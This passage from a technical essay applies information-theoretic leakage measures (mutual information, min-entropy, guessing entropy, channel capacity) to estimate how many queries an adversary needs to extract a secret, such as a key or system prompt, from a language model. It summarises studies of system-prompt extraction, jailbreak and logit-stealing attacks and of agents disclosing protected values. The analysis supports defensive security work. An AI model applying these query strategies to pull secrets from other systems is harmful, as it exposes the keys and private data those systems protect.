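When the remaining uncertainty is near zero, it closely determines the adversary's chance of guessing the secret, because both columns approach 100%. In the middle of the scale, it says much less about that chance. The bottom row describes a conversation that has leaked only one bit, yet the adversary's chance can be anything from 1 in 5,000 to better than 1 in 9.

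### Smith's two programs and the rare disclosure

In *Quantifying Information Flow Using Min-Entropy*, Smith (2011) uses two small programs to argue that this weakness matters for security. Smith gives the figures for a secret 64-bit number, with all values equally likely.

One program outputs the number if it is divisible by 8 and outputs 1 otherwise. Both programs are deterministic, so the leakage equals the entropy of the output. An output of 1 has probability 7/8 and contributes 0.17 bits. The other possible outputs each have probability 2^(−64) and together contribute 8 bits. This program therefore leaks 8.17 bits and leaves 55.83 bits of uncertainty. An adversary who sees the output can name the number at least 1/8 of the time.

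The other program always outputs the last nine bits of the number. It leaks 9 bits and leaves 55 unknown, so the adversary's guess succeeds with probability 2^(−55), or about 1 in 36 quadrillion.

The program that always reveals nine bits leaks slightly more by mutual information than the one that sometimes reveals everything, but it gives an attacker a much smaller chance of guessing the secret in one try. This difference in guessing chance grows with the size of the secret. In Smith's general versions, for a secret of 8k bits, the program that sometimes reveals everything leaks about k + 0.17 bits, and the chance of guessing stays at 1/8. The other program leaks k + 1 bits, and the chance falls to 2^(−(7k−1)).

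Smith also used the programs to show that Fano's inequality can't be made much stronger in general, because any inequality based on H(S|X) alone has to hold for both. In the simplified form he used, with h(e) rounded up to 1, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of 86% for the program with the divisibility check, where the true error is just under 87.5%. For the program that reveals nine bits, it gives a minimum of 84%, although the adversary is almost certain to be wrong.

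A language model could easily behave like the program with the divisibility check. Suppose an assistant has a random 128-bit key in its context. Whatever the key is, the assistant states it in full in 1% of conversations and reveals nothing about it in the other 99%. The remaining uncertainty is 0.99 × 128 = 126.72 bits, so the total leakage is only 1.28 bits. A model that always revealed the first two bits of the key would leak more, 2 bits, but the adversary would have almost no chance of guessing the rest.

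The leakage would fall further, to 1.20 bits, if the assistant made up a random key in the 99% of conversations where it now reveals nothing, because the adversary could no longer tell when the stated key was real. The stated key would still have a 1% chance of being correct, and an adversary who could try it on the real system would be only slightly worse off.

The figure of 1.28 bits is still useful when compared with the size of the secret. When all secrets are equally likely, the share of conversations that reveal the whole secret is at most I(S;X)/H(S). Here the limit is 1.28/128 = 1%, which equals the true rate. To guarantee from mutual information alone that fewer than one in a million conversations reveal the whole key, a defender would have to show that the leakage is below 0.000128 bits.

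### Measures built on guessing

Smith's remedy was to start from the chance of a correct guess. He calls this chance the vulnerability. Before the conversation it is V(S), the highest prior probability. Afterwards it is V(S|X), the highest posterior probability averaged over transcripts. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ (V(S|X) / V(S)).

Min-entropy leakage measures how many times more likely the adversary is to guess the secret in one try after seeing the output, with each bit standing for a doubling. The program with the divisibility check leaks 61.00 bits by this measure, compared with 8.17 bits of mutual information. The program that reveals nine bits scores 9 on both measures. The assistant that states its key in 1% of conversations has a min-entropy leakage of 121.4 bits. When all secrets are equally likely, min-entropy leakage is never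 smaller than mutual information, which restates the 2^(−H(S|X)) bound.

When the priors are unequal, min-entropy leakage can be smaller than mutual information, and can even be zero when something has leaked. Smith gives the example of a cancer test in a population where 0.8% of people have the disease. The test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to 9.4%, but "no cancer" is still the best guess, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. The mutual information is 0.023 bits, about a third of the initial uncertainty of 0.067 bits. An assistant's responses can leak a rare health condition in the same way. Someone looking for people at high risk would find such a hint useful even though it never changes their best guess about any one person.

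A ratio can also make a trivial change look large. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) defines a second version of leakage as the difference V(S|X) − V(S). *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) explains why one might want it. If the chance of a correct guess rises from 2^(−1000) to 2^(−700), the ratio is 2^300, but the adversary still has no realistic hope of success. For the assistant with the key, the difference is 1 percentage point, which most readers will find easier to interpret than 1.28 or 121.4 bits.

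Guessing entropy suits an adversary who can keep trying, such as someone testing keys on a stolen file. It is the expected number of guesses when the adversary tries the secrets in order of decreasing probability. For a random four-digit code it is 5,000.5. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved that whenever the entropy is at least 2 bits,

expected number of guesses ≥ ¼ × 2^H(S) + 1.

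His proof finds the distribution with the most entropy for a given expected number of guesses. This is the geometric distribution, in which each probability is a fixed fraction of the one before, and its entropy gives the bound. For the four-digit code the bound is 2,501, about half the true value. If H(S|X) is also at least 2 bits, replacing H(S) with it gives a bound on the expected number of guesses after a conversation. Tănăsescu, Choudary and colleagues (2021) found the best possible bound of this type for high entropies and refined it for secrets with finitely many values. They tested it on side-channel attacks, where evaluators often report guessing entropy.

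Massey also proved that no useful bound exists in the other direction. Suppose one value has a probability of 99.9999%, and about a trillion others (2^40) share the remaining millionth equally. The entropy is only 0.00006 bits, yet the expected number of guesses is about 550,000, because when the first guess fails, the adversary needs about 550 billion more on average. A secret can therefore have a large guessing entropy and still be easy to guess. In an example from Smith's talk, one value has probability 1/2 and each of the others has probability 2^(−1000). The expected number of guesses is about 2^997, but the adversary's first guess is right half the time.

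The next table compares the measures for three programs that handle a random 64-bit secret. Two are Smith's pair, and the third, another of his examples, always reveals all but the last three bits.

| Measure | Reveals the secret if divisible by 8 | Always reveals the last nine bits | Always reveals all but the last three bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 8.17 | 9 | 61 |
| Min-entropy leakage (bits) | 61.00 | 9 | 61 |
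| Chance of success in one guess | 12.5% | 2^(−55) | 12.5% |
| Chance of success within eight guesses | 12.5% | 2^(−52) | 100% |
| Expected number of guesses | about 2^62.6 | about 2^54 | 4.5 |

The program with the divisibility check is the safest of the three by guessing entropy, but min-entropy leakage gives it the same score as the program that hides only three bits. Smith doubts that the two deserve the same score. The program that hides three bits is clearly worse if the adversary has several guesses. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the program with the divisibility check may be worse, because the adversary knows when the output is the real secret and can avoid guessing when it isn't.

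Gain functions let the analyst describe what the adversary wants. The analyst lists the guesses the adversary could make and assigns a gain g(w, s), usually between 0 and 1, to making guess w when the secret is s. Before the conversation, the adversary chooses the guess with the highest expected gain. After seeing the transcript, the adversary chooses again using the posterior, and the analyst averages the highest expected gain over transcripts. Gain-function leakage, or g-leakage, compares the values before and after as a ratio or a difference, so it measures how much the transcript helps with a specified goal. The goal could be to guess part of the secret, come close to it, or find it within three tries, and the analyst can include a penalty for errors. With a gain of 1 for naming the exact secret and 0 for anything else, the ratio version is min-entropy leakage.

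Alvim and colleagues show why the adversary's goal matters with the example of a file of 1,000 users' passwords, each with 10 random bits. The system reveals the password of one randomly chosen user. This raises the chance of success from 2^(−10000) to 2^(−9990) for an adversary who needs the whole file, and from 1 in 1,024 to certainty for one who needs any single password. Both chances grow by a factor of 2^10, so the ratio version of the leakage is 10 bits for both adversaries. The difference version is almost zero for the first and 0.999 for the second.

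Mutual information also fits this framework if gains may be negative. Suppose the adversary assigns a probability q(s) to every possible secret, instead of naming one, and gains log₂ q(s) when the secret is s. With the transcript, the best choice is the posterior, which has an expected gain of −H(S|X). Without the transcript, the highest expected gain is −H(S). The difference is I(S;X), so mutual information measures how much the transcript improves a forecast of the secret, which has other uses besides naming the secret. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) extends gain functions to guesses about any randomized function of the secret.

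### The case for mutual information

Mutual information is still worth keeping for conversations, mainly because it adds up over turns. Smith himself worried about how min-entropy leakage behaves when an adversary asks several questions. For a random four-digit code, "Is it 4071?" and "Is it below 5000?" both have a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit, because each doubles the chance of a correct guess from 1 to 2 in 10,000. But fourteen questions about single codes raise the chance to only 15 in 10,000, while fourteen well-chosen halving questions find the code. Mutual information distinguishes the two kinds of question after a single turn, with 0.0015 bits for a question about one code and 1 bit for a halving question.

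The min-entropy leakage of successive turns can also add up to something other than the leakage of the whole conversation. Suppose the adversary asks whether the code is 4071 and, after a "no", whether it lies in the lower half of the remaining codes. Each question leaks 1 bit of min-entropy when asked, so the turns leak almost exactly 2 bits in total on average. But the conversation has only three possible outcomes, so it raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 to 3 in 10,000, which is a leakage of 1.58 bits. With mutual information, the turns leak 0.0015 and 0.9999 bits on average, and their sum is exactly the total for the conversation. Boreale and Pampaloni leave min-entropy out of their general theory because it is neither concave nor convex, although they can still handle the probability of error on which it depends.

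Mutual information also limits how much the transcript can help an adversary with any inference task about the secret. If the adversary's gain lies between 0 and 1, the transcript can raise the expected gain by at most √(I(S;X) × ln 2 / 2). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far the posterior can move from the prior on average. A total leakage of 0.01 bits raises the chance of success at any such task by at most 5.9 percentage points. The limit is useful only for small leaks, since 1 bit allows a rise of 59 points. A min-entropy leakage of zero does not guarantee a comparable limit, as the cancer test shows.

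Defenders of min-entropy can reply that its highest leakage over all possible priors is an upper limit on the ratio version of leakage for every gain function with values from 0 to 1. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* calls this the "miracle" theorem. The highest mutual information over all priors can't exceed that limit either, a result that Smith listed as a conjecture in 2011 and Alvim and colleagues cite as proved in 2014. A small value is therefore a very strong guarantee, but a system can have a large one even when its average leakage is tiny. Smith describes a channel that outputs a 64-bit secret about once in 1,024 uses and a random value otherwise. Its highest mutual information is about 0.05 bits, but its highest min-entropy leakage is 54 bits.

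Braun and colleagues criticise mutual information with an example that can also count in its favour. They describe two systems, each with three equally likely secrets. One leaks 1/3 of a bit and the other 2/3, but an adversary's best single guess is right 2/3 of the time in both. The higher mutual information reflects extra knowledge that the one-guess success rate does not measure. Each output of the leakier system rules out one secret, so two guesses always suffice, while in the other system two guesses succeed only 5/6 of the time.

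Repeated observation further strengthens the case for using an average, because an average describes a long series better than a single event. The assistant described earlier states its 128-bit key in 1% of conversations. If an adversary opens 100 conversations about the same key, each with an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one reveals the key is 63%, and the total leakage is 81.1 bits. If the assistant instead gave away the same two bits of the key in every conversation, the total after 100 conversations would still be 2 bits.

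## Leakage per answer and the number of questions needed

The chain rule divides the total leakage of a conversation among its answers. If no answer can leak more than a certain amount, a short conversation can't leak much, and an adversary needs some minimum number of questions to learn the whole secret.

### The capacity of one answer

The capacity, C, is the most bits one response can carry about the secret, for any query the service allows and any prior over the secret. A chatbot's responses also depend on the conversation so far, so C must be the maximum over every possible earlier transcript too.

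The definition includes all priors because the adversary's probabilities change during the conversation. Checking whether a random four-digit code is 4071 leaks only 0.0015 bits. But if earlier answers have raised the probability of 4071 to 1/2, the same check leaks 1 bit. The capacity of such a check is therefore 1 bit. A defender who multiplied 0.0015 by the number of questions could badly underestimate the total leakage.

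The limit on a whole conversation follows from the chain rule. The leakage per answer in turn t, I(S; Aₜ | Qₜ, Xₜ₋₁), is an average over the earlier transcripts and queries that could occur. For any particular transcript, the adversary's posterior serves as the prior for the next answer, so that answer leaks at most C bits. The average over transcripts can't exceed C either, and adding up T turns gives

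I(S;X) ≤ T × C.

To know the secret for certain, the adversary has to bring the remaining uncertainty down to zero, which means that I(S;X) equals H(S). This takes at least H(S)/C questions. An adversary who accepts a small chance of error, ε, may need slightly fewer. If there are K equally likely secrets, Fano's inequality allows at most h(ε) + ε × log₂(K − 1) bits to remain, so

T ≥ [log₂ K − h(ε) − ε × log₂(K − 1)] / C.

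With fewer questions than this, every strategy fails more often than ε. Having this many questions doesn't guarantee success, though. *Games for Security under Adaptive Adversaries*, by Antonopoulos and Terauchi, describes two systems that each hold a secret string of bits. One tells the adversary whether a guess matches the whole string, and the other gives the value of any single bit the adversary asks about. Each has two possible replies and a capacity of 1 bit, so H(S)/C gives a minimum of 128 questions for a 128-bit key with either system. That many are enough when the system reveals single bits, but the adversary needs about 2^127 on average when it only checks whole guesses.

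Antonopoulos and Terauchi replace capacity with an exact test, framed as a game. The adversary aims to find the secret with probability r after n queries. In each round, the adversary picks a query and sets a new target probability for each possible reply. The average of the new targets, weighted by the probability of each reply, must equal the current target. The defender then picks the reply. After n rounds, the adversary wins if the probability of the most likely secret is at least the final target. They prove that the adversary can win this game exactly when some attack finds the secret with probability r or more in n queries.

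For a single check of a random four-digit code, the adversary can win when r is 2 in 10,000 by setting a target of 1 after "yes" and 1/9,999 after "no". If r is any higher, the defender wins by replying "no".

### Counting the possible replies

Nobody can calculate C directly for a language model, since the definition covers every query and every prior, but counting the possible replies gives an upper limit. A response can't leak more than its entropy, which is at most log₂ k if the response has k possible values. If a service returns only "yes", "no" or one fixed refusal, C is at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the four-digit code takes at least nine questions.

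The count of possible responses has to include refusal because a model's decision to refuse may depend on the secret. A model that refuses exactly when the truthful answer would be "yes" gives away as much as one that answers. If refusals don't depend on the secret, each response leaks at most 1 bit, so the limit of 1.58 bits is higher than necessary.

Counting the possible transcripts can give a tighter limit on leakage than multiplying the numbers of possible answers at each turn. Phan, Bang and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks*, do this for deterministic programs that an adversary runs several times. The total leakage is at most the logarithm of the number of different sequences of observations. In their example, the secret is a whole number from 1 to 6, and each run shows whether it is at least as large as a number the adversary chooses. An adversary who tries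 4, then 5 if the secret is at least 4 and 3 if it is smaller, can see four different sequences, so two runs leak at most 2 bits. If the six values are equally likely, two of the sequences have probability 1/3 and the other two have probability 1/6, so the actual leakage is 1.92 bits.

The same method shows that a password checker leaks little. Fourteen checks of different four-digit codes can end in only 15 ways, because either one of the 14 guesses matches or none does. The total leakage is therefore at most log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits under any prior, compared with 14 bits from T × C.

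Counting also works well for some interfaces to commercial models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) considers an adversary who wants a model's logits, the scores from which it calculates probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The interface returns only one token per query but lets the customer adjust the scores of a limited number of tokens. Dividing the information in the logits by the most that one reply can carry gives a minimum of 1.53 queries per logit for 6 bits of precision and 3.57 for 23 bits. The paper's best attack of this kind needed only about one more query per logit than this minimum. The calculation assumes the logits are independent and evenly spread over a fixed range. A more realistic prior would have less entropy and so give a lower minimum.

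Counting the possible answers gives a much weaker limit for free text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 100,000^500 different answers of 500 tokens, and the logarithm of that number is about 8,300 bits. This is 65 times the entropy of a 128-bit key, so one answer could reveal the whole key without exceeding the limit. Most of those answers are gibberish that the model would never write, and most of the variation among the rest has nothing to do with the secret, but counting can't show how much of it depends on the secret.

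Sorting free-text answers into three categories doesn't limit what they leak, because the adversary sees the full wording. When Fairoze and colleagues asked models directly for their secret numbers, some models denied having a secret, while others acknowledged confidential instructions and withheld them. A tester might record both as refusals, but if the wording varies with the secret, it leaks information that the three categories leave out. To stay within the limit of 1.58 bits, a service has to send exactly the same refusal every time and keep the timing of its replies constant.

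### Fourteen questions, or at least 27

With truthful yes-or-no answers, C is 1 bit. The four-digit code has 13.29 bits of entropy, so identifying it with certainty takes at least 14 questions. The adversary can do it in 14 by halving the list of remaining codes each time. Fourteen questions fixed in advance also work, because any number below 10,000 can be written with 14 binary digits and each question can ask for one of them.

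An adversary who accepts a 1% chance of error still needs 14 questions. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can produce only 8,192 different transcripts, and the adversary can make only one guess per transcript, so the guess is right at most 82% of the time. Stopping as soon as the code is known lowers the average slightly. An adversary who halves the list as evenly as possible needs 13 questions for 6,384 of the codes and 14 for the other 3,616, for an average of 13.36.

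Now suppose that each answer is wrong with probability 0.11, independently of the secret and of the other errors. The mutual information between the secret and an answer is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy it still has when the secret is known. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of at most 1 bit, and the errors leave h(0.11) = 0.50 bits even when the secret is known. One answer can therefore leak at most 0.50 bits, which is the capacity.

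For a 1% chance of error, the formula gives (13.29 − 0.08 − 0.13)/0.50 = 26.1, so the adversary needs at least 27 questions. This is a lower limit, and an adversary who simply repeats each question and takes the majority answer needs far more. No number of questions gives complete certainty, because unreliable answers never fully rule out a code.

It matters that the errors are independent. If the model decided once, at the start, whether to reverse all its answers, the adversary could find out by asking a question with a known answer. Every later answer would then carry a full bit. This is why the definition of capacity has to cover all earlier transcripts.

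### Remaining uncertainty as a curve

A single leakage figure applies only to conversations of one length. Köpf and Basin instead use a curve of the average uncertainty remaining after n queries, when the adversary follows the best strategy for n queries. The curve never rises, since an adversary can always ignore the last answer. It starts at H(S) and can't fall by more than C bits per query on average.

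The table gives points on the curve for the four-digit code in three cases. For the unreliable answers, it gives the lower limit from T × C, since the true curve lies above that limit.

| Number of questions | Truthful yes-or-no answers (bits left) | Yes-or-no answers, each wrong 11% of the time (bits left, at least) | Truthful checks of single codes only (bits left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.29 | 13.29 | 13.29 |
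| 1 | 12.29 | 12.79 | 13.29 |
| 10 | 3.29 | 8.29 | 13.27 |
| 13 | 0.36 | 6.79 | 13.27 |
| 14 | 0 | 6.29 | 13.27 |
| 27 | 0 | 0 | 13.25 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 6.14 |
| 9,999 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A defender can use such a curve to choose how many questions to allow. The curve also distinguishes the two kinds of truthful answer in the table, which have the same capacity of 1 bit.

The curve also shows the benefit of choosing each query based on earlier answers. Bultan's university lecture slides, *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (2021), use a secret with four possible values, 1 to 4, and three possible queries. The queries separate 1 from the rest, 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and 4 from the rest. An adaptive adversary starts with the even split and then picks the query that separates the remaining pair, so the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1 and then 0. An adversary who fixes the queries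 in advance can't know which pair will remain, so 0.5 bits are left on average after two queries, and it takes a third to reach zero.

Finding the best strategy is usually impractical. The time an exhaustive search takes grows roughly as the number of possible queries raised to the power rⁿ, where r is the number of possible replies and n is the number of turns. With ten queries, two replies and five turns, that is 10^32. Köpf and Basin therefore use a greedy approximation, which picks at each turn the query that leaves the least uncertainty about the secret on average.

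A greedy adversary can miss a leak that takes two steps. In the earlier example where a model reports a coin toss R and then S XOR R, neither answer leaks anything alone, so a greedy adversary would prefer any other question that leaked even 0.01 bits. The greedy approximation is still a real strategy, so its curve can only lie on or above the best strategy's curve, as can any curve measured on a real model.

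Köpf and Basin tried the method on simulated circuits that do arithmetic with a secret key, where the adversary sees only how long each calculation takes. For integer multiplication, the time depends on the number of 1s in the key. For exponentiation in finite fields, one timing revealed more than the number of 1s but not the whole key, and a second could reveal the rest. The method has to list every possible key, so they used keys of at most 8 bits, and nobody could apply the method directly to a 128-bit key in a model's context.

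*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) plots a similar curve for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks and exchange messages. It counts the different protected values the agents have disclosed by each turn of a scripted interaction, rather than measuring bits. The average rose from 0.020 per interaction after one turn to 0.321 after 20. Of the 311 first-time disclosures in 970 interactions, 188 came in turns 2 and 3, 35 in turns 4 to 10, and 69 in turns 11 to 20.

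Extrapolating from the first three turns at a constant rate would have given about 1.4 disclosures by turn 20, more than four times the actual figure. However, most disclosures followed requests to confirm something, so a script with those requests in other places might have produced a different curve.

### Measurements on seven models

Kaneko and Baldwin presented the best-known attempt to relate leakage to the number of queries at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. Their formula for the minimum number of queries, in the notation used here, is

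T ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I,

where ε is the accepted chance of failure and I is the leakage per query. It predicts that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries.

They tested this prediction on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks aimed to extract system prompts, obtain harmful answers that a model should refuse (jailbreaks), or recover articles that a model had been made to forget. Each attack stopped when it succeeded or reached 2,000 queries. In the fixed attacks, the target model repeatedly paraphrased a starting instruction without regard to its earlier responses. The adaptive attacks used two published methods that revise each attempt based on earlier responses.

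Kaneko and Baldwin used neural networks to estimate I for each of the four levels of visibility mentioned earlier, which range from the answer text alone to the text with token probabilities and reasoning. They plotted I against the number of queries on logarithmic scales, where inverse proportion appears as a straight line with a slope of −1.

| Model | Slope, adaptive attacks | Reported p-value for a slope of −1 | Slope, fixed attacks |
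|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | 0.978 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | 0.854 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.881 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.230 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.393 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.039 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.459 | 0.26 |

The slopes for adaptive attacks range from −0.97 to −1.03, very close to the prediction. Those for fixed attacks range from −0.32 to 0.26, which makes sense because a fixed attack can't use what the responses reveal. Attacks needed roughly a thousand queries when only the answer text was visible, roughly a hundred with token probabilities added, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. The overall drop is larger than the tenfold cut mentioned earlier.

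Kaneko and Baldwin write that no adaptive slope differs detectably from −1, with every p-value above 0.05, but their table gives 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. That value is only weak evidence against a slope of −1, since one result below 0.05 is expected among about twenty tests. The high p-values are harder to explain. According to the caption, each is the smallest p-value from tests on the separate attack types. If the slope were −1 and there were three independent tests, the smallest p-value would reach 0.978 only about once in 90,000 tries, so the column may not contain what the caption describes. It is also unclear which tests were run, because the description of the set-up lists GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 only for jailbreaks, while the caption describes averages over all three attacks for every model.

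A more basic difficulty is that *I* measures information about whether an attack succeeded, not about the secret itself, so the results concern the number of attempts before an attack works.

Using a success label could also produce part of the pattern by itself. The mutual information I cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is only 0.011 bits if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and 0.081 bits if one in 100 does. Harder attacks therefore need more queries and have a lower maximum I, whether or not the formula is correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed attacks should then show a similar slope, and they don't.

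Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how randomly the models chose their words. Less random text lowered the estimated leakage and raised the number of queries, and the slope stayed near −1. That slope means the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leakage, although they call the rise in the adversary's effort exponential. Reducing randomness does not lower leakage for every secret. In the four-digit code example, random errors protect the code, and removing them would double the capacity from 0.50 bits to 1.

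### The error in the theorem

Kaneko and Baldwin state the formula as their Theorem 1, for any target and any adaptive strategy. A simple case contradicts it. Suppose the secret is one fair bit and the model states it truthfully when asked. Then I is 1 bit, and one question reveals the secret with no chance of error. But the formula gives a minimum of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 questions for a 1% chance of error, and the minimum grows without limit as ε approaches zero. It even gives a minimum of one question for a 50% chance of error, which anyone can achieve by guessing.

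The proof goes wrong just after Fano's inequality. Call Fano's limit on the remaining uncertainty F, so that F = h(ε) + ε × log₂(K − 1). Fano's inequality and the chain rule together give

T × I ≥ H(S) − F.

This is correct when I is the largest possible leakage per answer. Kaneko and Baldwin then state that F is less than log₂(1/ε) and conclude that T × I is at least log₂(1/ε). But F is subtracted in the inequality, so an upper limit on F gives only T × I ≥ H(S) − log₂(1/ε). For the one-bit secret and a 1% chance of error, the right-hand side is 1 − 6.6 = −5.6, which T × I always exceeds because it can't be negative. Both the preprint and the conference version contain this step.

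The paper then derives a different bound for secrets with K equally likely values, and this one survives:

T ≥ [(1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1] / I.

The derivation uses the mistaken equality described earlier, in which T answers leak exactly T times as much as one, but it requires only that they leak at most that much. The result is a slightly weaker form of the bound at the start of this section, with h(ε) rounded up to 1. It gives 25 questions instead of 27 for the four-digit code with unreliable answers, and correctly gives no minimum for the one-bit secret. For a chatbot, whose answers depend on one another, I has to be the capacity.

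When K is large, the surviving bound is higher than the formula in Theorem 1, so the formula is true but weak. At a 1% chance of error, this happens when there are about 210 or more equally likely values. Finding a 128-bit key takes at least 127 truthful yes-or-no answers, but the formula gives a minimum of only seven. For a secret of any fixed size, the formula becomes false again once ε is small enough. With ε at one in a million, it gives a minimum of 20 questions for the four-digit code, although 14 truthful answers are enough to identify it with certainty.

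When each answer is weak, the number of questions needed does grow in proportion to log(1/ε) and to 1/I, so the formula is right up to a constant factor. Suppose the secret is one fair bit and each answer is wrong 45% of the time, independently. An adversary who keeps asking until one answer has come up 23 more times than the other will be wrong just under 1% of the time, after about 225 questions on average. The formula gives 920, about four times too many.

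Kaneko and Baldwin also describe a sharp transition, in which an adversary needs roughly 1/ε queries when almost nothing leaks but only about log(1/ε) when a small, fixed amount leaks. If the responses are independent of a fixed secret, no number of queries improves the adversary's guess.

*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article about the paper published by the authors' university, MBZUAI, turns the result into a rule for services: an adversary who gets I bits per query and N queries an hour can gain at most N × I bits an hour. This is the T × C bound again, and it is correct if I is the capacity for the secret that needs protection. The experiments' estimates can't replace C, because they concern the success label and come from neural networks designed to give lower bounds on I.

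The number of queries also has to include those from every conversation and account the adversary can use to ask about the same secret. A service that truthfully answers 20 yes-or-no questions a day could give away a four-digit code on the first day and a 128-bit key within a week, unless it changes the secret before then.

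## When nearly the whole secret can be recovered

A conversation gives away the whole secret when I(S;X) = H(S), which means that the remaining uncertainty, H(S|X), is zero. H(S|X) is an average of posterior entropies, which are never negative, so it is zero only if all of them are zero. A posterior has zero entropy only when one secret has probability 1. Full recovery therefore requires that no two possible secrets can produce the same transcript.

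Truthful answers can give away the whole secret. If an adversary asks 14 yes-or-no questions, each roughly halving the list of possible four-digit codes, each of the 10,000 codes produces a different sequence of answers. If two of the codes shared a sequence, an average of 0.0002 bits of uncertainty about the code would remain.

A language model that samples its text usually can't meet the condition. Its last step gives every token a probability above zero, so it could in principle write any response whatever the code is. Every secret then survives every finite transcript, though perhaps with a tiny probability. Take the model that gives a wrong answer one time in a hundred, and suppose it says "yes" five times to the same question, with independent errors. The odds in favour of "yes" are 99⁵ to 1, or about 9.5 billion to 1, but they are still finite. The leakage can come as close to H(S)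 as the adversary likes without reaching it in any finite number of turns. (Some services discard the least likely tokens before sampling. This makes some probabilities exactly zero, and full recovery may become possible again.)

An adversary rarely cares about the last fraction of a bit, because a very low remaining uncertainty already guarantees a good guess. It matters more whether the leakage keeps approaching H(S) as the conversation grows or levels off below it.

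### Secrets that no question can separate

The leakage stays below H(S) if the model behaves identically under two different secrets. Boreale and Pampaloni call two secrets indistinguishable when every strategy produces the same responses with the same probabilities under both. In their model, no strategy, however long, can separate two secrets if every allowed query, asked once, gets each response with the same probability under both.

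This sorts the secrets into groups. Write G for the group that contains the actual secret. The best an adversary can hope for is to learn G, and since the secret determines its own group, I(S;G) is simply H(G). So

highest possible leakage = H(G),

uncertainty that always remains = H(S|G) = H(S) − H(G).

The leakage can approach H(S) only if every group contains a single secret. Suppose a model truthfully answers any question about the first two digits of a random four-digit code and gives the same refusal to every other question. The codes fall into 100 groups of 100, one for each pair of first digits. The conversation can leak at most 6.64 of the code's 13.29 bits, however long it lasts.

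Antonopoulos and Terauchi describe a more extreme case, in which a program ignores the adversary's input and reports only whether the secret contains an even or an odd number of 1s. This splits the possible 128-bit keys into two equal groups, so for a random key the first answer leaks 1 bit and later answers leak nothing.

Boreale and Pampaloni give the example of a table of ten hospital records with the names removed. An attacker knows that a certain patient is in the table and can ask the hospital for that patient's ZIP code, age and discharge date. The initial uncertainty is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Two pairs of records agree on all three attributes, so the attacker can distinguish only eight groups. The patient belongs to one of those pairs with probability 4/10, in which case 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the maximum leakage is 2.92 bits. That remaining bit also leaves the diagnosis uncertain,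 since it is either heart disease or flu in one pair and either obesity or heart disease in the other.

The groups depend on which queries the service allows and on what the adversary can see. If the hospital also answered a question about the patient's sex, the answer might split one of the pairs. A visible response time can also split groups, so a defender has to work out the groups again when the interface changes.

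### The same limit for fixed and adaptive strategies

Boreale and Pampaloni prove that an adversary can attain the limit H(G), at least in the long run, without adapting its queries to earlier answers. If the answers are deterministic, asking every allowed query once, in any order, leaks exactly H(G). If the answers are random, the leakage from a fixed list that keeps repeating every query approaches H(G) as the list grows. The result holds for any prior and for their other measures of uncertainty, such as the probability of a wrong guess.

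In the noisy version of the hospital example, the hospital adds −1, 0 or 1 at random to the patient's age each time it answers. Different ages still give different distributions of answers, so the groups stay the same and unlimited questioning still approaches 2.92 bits. But the best strategy with two questions leaks only about 2.4 bits, whereas with exact ages, asking for the age and the ZIP code would give all 2.92.

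Adapting can therefore save questions without raising the limit, and the paper also bounds the saving. Suppose an adaptive strategy lasts at most *l* turns and draws on *h* different queries. The adversary can instead ask each of the *h* queries *l* times in a fixed order. The record then contains an unused answer to whatever the adaptive strategy would have asked next, so the adversary can replay that strategy from the record. This means a fixed strategy of *h* × *l* queries leaks at least as much. If the answers are deterministic, repeats add nothing and *h* queries are enough.

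In some systems the fixed strategy really does need that many. Boreale and Pampaloni imagine N numbered envelopes, one of which contains a secret bit. Each of the others contains the number of the envelope with the bit. An adaptive adversary opens any envelope, follows its directions and has the bit after at most two steps. A fixed list that is certain to find the bit has to include all N envelopes. (The authors put its length at N − 1, but that list fails when the bit is in the envelope left out.)

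Antonopoulos and Terauchi build a similar program for secrets of any length. It compares the adversary's guess with the secret. If the guess matches every bit before the last, the reply reveals the last bit. Otherwise the reply reveals every bit except the last. Two adaptive queries find a 128-bit key, whereas a fixed list needs 2¹²⁷ queries to be certain of finding it. This large gap comes from the last bit. The gap is smaller for near-full recovery, because a single query of any kind almost always reveals the other 127 bits.

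How much adapting saves also depends on which questions are available. Suppose the adversary may ask only whether the four-digit code is at least some number *k*. The adversary can find the code in at most 14 questions by halving the remaining range each time. A fixed list needs a question for every *k* from 1 to 9,999, since only the question about *k* separates the code *k* from the one just below it. Boreale and Pampaloni's bound, the number of different questions that halving might use, is also 9,999. But if the adversary may ask about the code's binary digits, 14 fixed questions suffice, so a defender gains nothing by blocking adaptive questioning.

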